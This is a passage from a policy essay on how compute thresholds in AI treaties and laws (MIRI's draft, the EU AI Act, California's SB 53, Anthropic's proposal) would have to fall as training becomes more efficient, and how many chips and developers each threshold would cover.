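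MIRI's draft sets that size at 16 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP per second, so 16 of them running at full speed take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and would reach about 5 × 10²³ in a year. In the example above, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to 5 × 10²³ FLOP after 4.8 years at *g* = 3 and after 1.3 years at *g* = 60. From then on, the cluster limit has to shrink by a factor of *g* each year. At *g* = 3, it would drop from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and to about one after two and a half years.

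*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example at the scale of large companies. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. The paper concludes that governments must either expand monitoring over time or start by monitoring far more chips than they initially need to. Barnett adds that if people learn to train one model across many separate clusters, each within the limit, small clusters become dangerous sooner.

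A threshold in FLOP does not depend on what a FLOP costs, so cheaper chips do not require governments to lower it, but they do make it easier for more people to reach. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chip time for 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million. If the compute needed falls a hundredfold, the cost falls to $700,000 at the same chip prices. That takes 4.2 years at *g* = 3, and if the price performance of chips continues to double every two years, the cost by then is about $160,000.

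Better chips also make small clusters dangerous sooner, because the same money buys more FLOP per second. The draft partly accounts for this by counting chips in H100-equivalents, so an owner of faster chips may keep fewer of them.

Chip makers made some of their gains by having chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, so one FLOP can involve more or less work than another. The draft counts the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the official total by switching to shorter numbers.

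### Sudden jumps

The formula spreads efficiency gains evenly over time, but their sizes vary widely. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much, and "every once in a while very large ones" equivalent to about ten times as much.

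The best-studied large improvement is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 models of other designs and estimated that a transformer needs 7.2 times less compute to predict text equally well, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This one change was worth nearly two years of progress at the average rate the paper measured. The paper also tested whether progress sped up after each year from 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced difference only for 2017.

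A similar jump under a treaty would use up most of a tenfold margin, and a jump at the top of the interval would be more than four times the margin. Scher and colleagues worry most about the lack of warning. If progress were exactly threefold every year, officials would have plenty of time to see the treaty becoming unstable, but a single discovery might leave them almost none.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the size of such a jump depends on how much compute a developer uses. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that this advantage would be about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models and about 350-fold at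 the scale of 2023 models.

The transformer's advantage grows with compute because its prediction error falls faster. Above a floor that no model can get below, error falls roughly as *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute, and α is larger for the transformer. To match an LSTM trained with *C* FLOP, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to *C* raised to a power less than one, so the saving grows with *C*. The other improvements tested, such as better activation functions and position encodings, gave a total gain of less than tenfold, and about the same at every scale. At small scale, all the improvements together, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

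This could help a treaty, because if small training runs benefit less from new methods, *g* should fall as the ceiling falls, and the later dates in the table are too early. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured gains using 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute. From 2019 to 2025, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better models a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the threshold would take more than seven years to fall a hundredfold. Ho and colleagues also saw no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones by using every modern method.

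But 10¹⁹ FLOP is a thousand times below the lowest ceiling in the table. Nearer that ceiling, the roughly sixfold yearly fall that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers points to faster progress, though distillation may have contributed. It would be unwise to rely on *g* slowing before the ceiling reaches 10²².

Gundlach and colleagues caution that the measured value of *g* depends on the baseline method. They imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its yearly gain relative to them is zero. For a treaty, *g* should be measured against the best methods in use when negotiators set *T*₀, because a rate measured against much older methods may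 be too high.

### Longer inference

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. Three involve fine-tuning, expanding or reusing parts of existing models. The fourth, running the model for longer, requires no extra training compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the trade. A tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a 10^0.7-fold (fivefold) increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. If developers can use *n* times more inference than the treaty's drafters assumed, the ceiling becomes

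*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ / (*gᵗ* × *n*^0.7)

A hundredfold increase in inference requires an immediate 25-fold cut in the threshold, the same cut that nearly three years of ordinary progress would require at *g* = 3.

This correction applies to the threefold rate, which comes from studies of pre-training and leaves out inference. Applying it to Scher's faster rates would count part of the gain twice, because those rates come from tests that include reasoning models.

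Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about tenfold on tests of mathematics and science, which may exceed the transformer's gain on the same tests. A comparison of two Anthropic models also showed a gain of about tenfold and suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The estimates rest on a few models and on guesses about which model was built from which. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

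Small models can benefit too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites recursive self-aggregation, a technique that helped a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters match OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting.

However, many techniques reach a plateau, after which extra inference adds nothing. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times more inference, although companies are raising the plateaus quickly. Inference also helps most on tasks with checkable answers or many steps. And since every use needs the extra compute, a hundredfold increase means running about a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference take a lot of compute, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and a treaty would already supervise those. That protection is weakest when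 a developer needs only a few very good answers.

### A new method of building AI

All these estimates describe deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Researchers might find another way to build capable AI, and past trends can't be used to predict how much compute it would need. Scher and colleagues expect that other methods would probably use far less than deep learning, and they concede that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. Their draft defines AI broadly so that developers can't escape the rules by calling a new method something else, but this doesn't make the method easier to detect, since inspectors find violators mainly through their chips.

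The chance of such a discovery cannot be estimated from the table, but the human brain shows that learning can take much less compute than today's training does. Several estimates of how far efficiency could improve start from this comparison.

### How low could the requirement go?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. It assumes that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP used in training were as useful as one in the brain, training methods could become 100,000 times more efficient before matching the brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same figure for the gap between language models and people.

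Algorithms could probably become even more efficient than the brain. People spend little of their time on focused study, the material they learn from could be better, and evolution is a blind search that had to fit the brain into a body. Forethought estimates that this leaves room for a further gain of 10⁴-fold to 10¹⁰-fold, for a total of 10⁹-fold to 10¹⁵-fold, with a midpoint of 10¹².

The first part of that sum now looks too large. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within a hundredfold of the brain if we again make the crude assumption that all FLOP are equally useful. That lowers Forethought's total to between 10⁶-fold and 10¹²-fold. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which a model has to learn from data.

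*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a much lower limit on efficiency gains, 10⁵-fold over 2025 methods, and calls the figure highly speculative. It draws on three rough arguments. The first estimates the minimum compute for training, based on the number of parameters and the amount of data a model must have. The second compares the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP with an earlier estimate that human-level AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train, which implies a 10¹²-fold gap. The third is that efficiency improved about 10⁴-fold in the decade after 2014, and *GATE* gives better than even odds that it will do so again.

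Progress could also slow long before reaching any physical limit, because each improvement may take more research than the last. At *g* = 3, even *GATE*'s limit is more than ten years away, and at *g* = 60 it is less than three years away.

Barnett suggests that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example once the limit had to fall below what one consumer chip can do. An H100 can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A consumer graphics card a third as fast would manage 10²², the level in the table's 10,000-fold column. At today's chip speeds, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would come within reach of a consumer card running for a year in 8.4 years at *g* = 3 and in 2.2 years at *g* = 60. If cards double in speed every two years at the same price, the first figure falls to 6.4 years and the second barely changes.

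If the requirement stopped falling at 10²⁴ FLOP, the brain's figure, a developer would need about 32 H100s for a year to train a dangerous model. Governments would have to monitor clusters that small indefinitely, but better methods would stop adding to the enforcement burden, and ordinary computers would not need monitoring until chips became much faster.

If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the 10⁵-fold improvement in *GATE* implies that the limit would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP. A limit that low would come too late to help, because a consumer card would already be able to do the training. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP today, the same improvement would lower the requirement only to 10²³ FLOP, which would take the card ten years. In general, a limit protects the treaty only if the remaining improvement is smaller than the ratio of the compute a dangerous model takes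 now to the compute a consumer chip can supply. Even the low end of Forethought's revised range is too large to meet this condition unless a dangerous model takes more than 10²⁸ FLOP today.

Scher and colleagues say that it is unclear whether governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

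## How do draft treaties and existing laws change their thresholds?

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms, with no exemption for their own agencies and militaries. Yudkowsky did not specify where the ceiling should start, how fast it should fall, or who would decide on each reduction.

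A draft treaty from the same year proposed a global compute cap that would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, which might include outside audits. The treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in methods that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes the AI more capable. This definition covers both catch-up and frontier progress. No article restricts such improvements, and the drafters planned to adjust the thresholds instead.

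Under the article on threshold revisions, the parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. They accept in the article that compute is an imperfect proxy and that dangerous AI will need less of it over time, partly because people will find better ways of prompting models. The parties must review the threshold, but they don't have to lower it. The article also has no voting rule, so one reluctant state might be able to block a reduction. A state that disliked a reduction could also leave the treaty on six months' notice.

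The drafters expected an international agency to take over the adjustments later. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training with lower-precision numbers, and the draft has no rule for converting those operations to 32-bit equivalents.

### A ban that starts below the frontier

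The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must declare it in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking permission.

The third threshold, 10²³ FLOP, limits post-training because the ban comes too late for many models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so no authority could withdraw them. The draft lets people keep using them but treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so no one may improve one with a large additional run.

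DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Roughly a fifth of that, or 8 × 10²³, was post-training, which is eight times the post-training limit. But if post-training methods improve threefold a year, a developer could get the same result within the limit in just under two years. The post-training limit is therefore a danger ceiling too, and the authority would have to lower it along with the others.

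In its commentary, MIRI describes the two thresholds as bets. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty takes effect. The second is that runs below 10²² FLOP, where no inspector checks the developer's methods, are too small to produce one even with methods discovered illegally after the treaty starts.

Scaling laws cannot replace these bets with a calculation because they forecast a model's loss rather than its abilities, and they hold only for fixed methods and data, both of which are improving quickly. MIRI thinks better predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement.

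MIRI also thought the best models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI is especially worried about automated researchers, because once many people have one, inspectors will struggle to check whether anyone is doing banned research.

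For these reasons MIRI chose a ban far below the 2025 frontier, although it did not consider that year's frontier models unacceptably dangerous. It would not necessarily keep the ban there. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, whereas someone who mainly fears job losses might want to stop AI from improving at all. If MIRI knew where the danger began, it would allow anything safely below that point.

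The last reason is the delay before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI assumed would be one to two years after publication. MIRI also assumed that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable by then. At a catch-up rate of *g* = 3, a 10²⁴ FLOP model trained two years later matches a 2025 model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. At *g* = 20, it matches a 2025 model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, a threshold set far below the 2025 frontier would allow models at or beyond that frontier on the day the ban took effect.

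Older treaties with numerical limits did not have this problem. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but the limit was as meaningful then as in 1974. Kilotons measure the explosion itself, whereas FLOPs measure an input to training a model, and the capability developers get from each FLOP keeps rising.

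### The European and Californian filters

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither law bans training a model, but SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and places further duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

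Lawmakers wrote the purpose of their compute thresholds into the rules for revising them. The European Commission may amend its threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but the aim is for it to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. Both thresholds are regulatory filters, so they should move with the leading models.

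Until recently, keeping a filter in step with the leading models meant raising it. Suppose the training compute of those models grows fourfold a year, as it did on average from 2010, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year. If a filter and a danger ceiling both start at 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 12 every year. After three years, the filter should be at 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the ceiling at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

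A threshold used as a filter covers more and more models if it stays fixed while they grow, including older ones that no longer stand out. Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise its threshold for this reason. Raising a threshold meant as a ceiling on danger for the same reason would defeat its purpose, because the number of models above it doesn't affect whether a model below it can cause a catastrophe.

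Setting a threshold wrong also has different consequences for filters and ceilings. If a filter is too low, a company does some unnecessary paperwork and can argue for an exemption. If it is too high, European law still lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. These remedies fit Heim and Koessler's view that compute should only decide which models get a closer look. If a treaty authority sets its ceiling too high, it may not find out until someone has trained a dangerous model.

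Neither threshold appears to have changed in 2026. The Commission does not seem to have acted on the advice to raise its threshold. California's first annual recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, and by then the state will have to consider a proposal to lower its threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure and its proposal

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of its 2026 releases stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, some by a wide margin. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain in ability and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

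McCandlish accepted that publishing such figures would cost Anthropic something against its competitors, but thought the matter important enough to justify it.

The disclosure covers only released models, and Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Charts that Kaplan published the same day, in an article on whether companies should limit a model's loss, include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has kept internal. The November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心.

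Even so, the disclosure exposes a weakness in California's compute threshold. Both SB 53 and McCandlish's figure count post-training compute, so most 2026 Claude models do not meet the state's definition of a frontier model. McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone could miss some capable models, and said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already escaped regulation for this reason.

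A filter follows the compute that leading developers use, so it may have to fall when they reach the frontier with less. A danger ceiling, by contrast, has to fall even if those developers use more compute every year.

McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it had recommended 10²⁵ since June. That recommendation comes from the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which proposes rules mainly for the American federal government. The framework calls for a new federal regime covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It does not ask California to amend SB 53.

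Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes any of these worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in independent evaluators. If a developer broke the rules or an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. The FLOP threshold only determines which developers must follow these rules.

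Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently, though it cannot see their figures. If it is right, a rule based on FLOP is more lenient towards efficient companies, and the 10²⁶ threshold was especially lenient towards Anthropic.

In October an American news outlet obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised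 to revise it.

David Sacks made the opposite criticism of the same draft, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, at least for most of its own models.

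Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper. But the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups. Chip time for a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, so a company could pass the compute test many times over without coming near $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If the bill keeps those tests, they will determine who is covered far more often than the compute threshold will.

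The same tests would make the framework a poor limit on dangerous models. As training becomes more efficient, small companies can train models that only the largest companies could train before, and they would remain exempt however low the compute threshold was set. Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It suggests adding a threshold based on capability rather than repeatedly lowering the compute threshold.

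### Who may change the number

The rules differ most over who decides on a change and who can stop it.

| Rule | Threshold | Who may change it | How soon | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yearly conference of the parties, later an agency | At the next conference | Not specified |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council | At once | The United States or China |
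| EU AI Act | Filter at 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Three to six months after it adopts the change | European Parliament or Council |
| California's SB 53 | Filter at 10²⁶ FLOP | State legislature, advised yearly by a state department | When it passes a new law | Legislature or governor |
| Proposal by Anthropic | Filter at 10²⁵ FLOP | An agency reviews it at least yearly | Not specified | Not specified, but courts check the agency |

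Scher and colleagues' treaty would prioritize speed by setting up a technical body whose Director-General could change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The Director-General could do the same for the size of cluster that people may own without supervision and the boundaries of banned research. The body would also monitor and evaluate models in the supervised range, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which should show how much training methods had improved.

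A change made by the Director-General lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Director-General can therefore respond to a sudden discovery within a day, but either government can restore the old threshold a month later by withholding approval. The article does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again. The Director-General might hesitate to do so, because the council appoints and can recall them.

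A month's delay matters little compared with a lasting veto. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls by about 9% in 30 days at *g* = 3, and by about 29% at *g* = 60. Over a Director-General's four-year term, it falls 81-fold even at *g* = 3. To keep pace, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP almost to 10²², below which the draft currently requires no supervision. The council would have to agree on a long series of reductions, and if it failed to agree on any one of them, the threshold would be too high.

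The two governments might well disagree about lowering the limit. Suppose companies in one country, either the United States or China, have better training methods. Under the same FLOP limit, they could train more capable models than the other country's companies. The authority would have to set the limit by the best methods anyone has, so each reduction would deprive the country with weaker methods of usable AI because of advances made elsewhere. Its government would have a reason to refuse the reduction and to doubt the evidence for it, especially if that evidence came from the other side's secret research.

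Negotiators could make the threshold fall by a fixed factor each year unless the council voted to hold it, so that a deadlock would lower the ceiling instead of freezing it. The draft's provisions for changing thresholds include no such schedule. A schedule would have to assume a rate in advance. If it assumed *g* = 3 and the true rate was 20, the ceiling would be about 44 times too high after two years. The Director-General's emergency power would still be necessary, and it would still be subject to the veto.

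The European procedure makes it harder for a single government to obstruct a change. The Commission amends the threshold through a delegated act, which fills in details of a law already passed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. Parliament can block the change with a majority of its members, but the Council needs a qualified majority, so one country cannot block it alone. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

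In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and lawmakers must then pass a bill and send it to the governor. This is the strongest legislative check of the five, and probably the slowest. The delay is tolerable because the threshold is a filter. If it is out of date for a year, some models escape reporting duties, but the state can still act against them under other laws.

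The US executive branch has acted much faster. President Biden's 2023 order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the reporting threshold and update it as needed, without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026, his administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. This amounted to a licensing system without a law establishing it, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

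State legislatures have been more cautious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do had become law. A treaty whose compute ceiling falls over time would need legislators to accept a strict rule that becomes stricter without their vote.

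Governments have already accepted a treaty whose limits can be tightened without a new round of ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. The tighter limits bind every party about six months later. The United States joined the treaty and amended its Clean Air Act to carry it out.

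Still, American courts have been wary of rules that an international body changes after ratification. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a decision by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide was a political commitment between governments, which American courts could not enforce as domestic law. A lower FLOP limit from a treaty council might meet the same objection. To avoid it, Congress could pass a law in advance directing an agency to adopt each new limit, or it could vote on every reduction itself. Voting each time would preserve the legislative check, but at *g* = 20 the limit would have to fall about 4.5-fold during a six-month debate to keep pace with algorithmic progress.

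## How many developers, chips and facilities does each lower threshold bring in?

A treaty authority can enforce a limit on FLOP only by monitoring the chips that perform them, so it has to convert each threshold into a number of chips. It does this with the formula for training compute, using each chip's effective speed instead of its peak speed.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume they do useful work half the time. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which also implies about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, one chip performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the length of the runs that produced GPT-4 and Grok 3.

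The table shows the cluster needed for a 100-day training run at each threshold. Rental costs are scaled from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. Purchase costs use a price of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, including its share of the server and networking, from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Power figures assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the ratio in March 2025 at xAI's 200,000-chip Colossus cluster, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

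| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power | Cost to rent | Cost to buy | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,600 | 17 MW | $70 million | $280–560 million | A few large companies and governments |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,160 | 1.7 MW | $7 million | $28–56 million | Many companies |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 116 | 170 kW | $700,000 | $2.8–5.6 million | Start-ups and universities |
| 10²³ FLOP | 12 | 17 kW | $70,000 | $280,000–560,000 | A university research group |
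| 10²² FLOP | 1 | 1.5 kW | $7,000 | $24,000–48,000 | An individual |

A danger ceiling moves down one row about every two years at *g* = 3 and about every nine months at *g* = 20.

The chip counts are approximate. Epoch AI estimates that 20 to 60% of a chip's time is useful, and a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets half as many operations from an H100. In the worst case, a run needs about five times as many chips as the table shows. But a developer who wants to stay hidden can use fewer chips for longer. Epoch AI thinks the longest run that makes commercial sense is about nine months, and 43 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. A developer with no product to launch could train for even longer.

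Smaller clusters are also much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore applies to clusters that intelligence agencies can probably locate from outside. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the cluster uses about as much electricity as 140 homes, which is less than many ordinary businesses use.

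### Who has trained models of each size

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models released by mid-2025 that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They came from about a dozen developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Two of them, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

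Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Many companies publish nothing about their training compute, so Epoch AI often had to infer it from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An authority that relied on public information would have been unsure about two in five of the candidates at this threshold. Smaller models get less attention from outsiders, so the uncertainty would probably grow as the threshold fell.

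By Epoch AI's count, developers had trained at least 324 models with more than 10²³ FLOP by mid-2025. Lowering a threshold a hundredfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, increases the number of known models above it about tenfold. The real increase is probably larger, because researchers are more likely to miss small models than large ones.

The number of models above a threshold also rises when the threshold stays the same. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. They expected total compute to grow about fourfold a year. Their median forecast was 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) by the end of 2028. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the medians for the same dates were 24 and 81.

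Epoch AI based its projection on spending on the largest training run and the number of models that developers publish each year. It reached a similar figure of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. It projected more than 200 by 2030, or 60 if investment stalls and 500 if it booms.

Both forecasts assume developers will keep increasing the compute used for their largest runs at close to the historical rate. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests the forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP are too high. Epoch AI left better training methods out of its projection because it found little evidence about how they affect investment. Both forecasts also cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records, cost over $1 million to train or attract many users or citations, so they leave out most models at low thresholds. Of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, only 156 were notable.

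Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. The median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. An agency that runs a regulatory filter of this kind can keep roughly the same number of staff, while one that enforces a danger ceiling needs more because its threshold moves away from the frontier and towards the many small developers.

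Counts of past models understate the work of enforcing a ban, because the authority has to watch everyone with enough chips to train a banned model, not only those who have already trained one.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that Google holds chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of that stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

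This concentration helps a treaty a great deal because inspectors with access to five companies' data centres would cover most of the world's capacity, whoever was using it. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent their chips. A start-up that wants 116 chips for a 10²⁴ FLOP run can rent them in a data centre that inspectors already know about. Lowering the threshold therefore gives inspectors more cloud customers to check without adding cloud data centres they have to find.

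The remaining 29% is harder to describe. Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other" owners, a category that excludes large cloud companies, leading AI developers and Chinese customers. Nobody appears to have published a count of the chips outside large data centres.

The best public survey of clusters does not fill the gap, because it leaves out smaller systems. Pilz and colleagues collected about 500 systems built from 2019 to 2025 and found that companies' share of the total performance had risen from 40% to 80%. About 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. They included a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it began operating. By March 2025, when Colossus led, the cutoff was about 2,000 H100s, so a cluster of 1,160 chips, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 100 days, would have been too small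 to include.

The survey also covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI, which maintained the data, has since replaced it with a dataset on data centres. The new dataset makes sense for tracking the AI industry, but it doesn't count the small clusters.

The share of the world's chip stock outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29% in less than two years, but the total stock grew so fast that the number of chips outside must have risen. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured.

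Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If inspectors missed 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would go unmonitored. That is enough for 17 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, or about 1,700 runs of 10²⁴. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year and inspectors still missed 1%, 520,000 would go unmonitored.

Some chips would be hard to find regardless of cluster size. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no sales records, and that governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. A government that expects a ban might also stockpile chips. Barnett proposes that governments limit direct sales to small buyers now and encourage those buyers to rent similar computing power from the cloud, which would avoid scattering the hardware.

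### How the two trends compound

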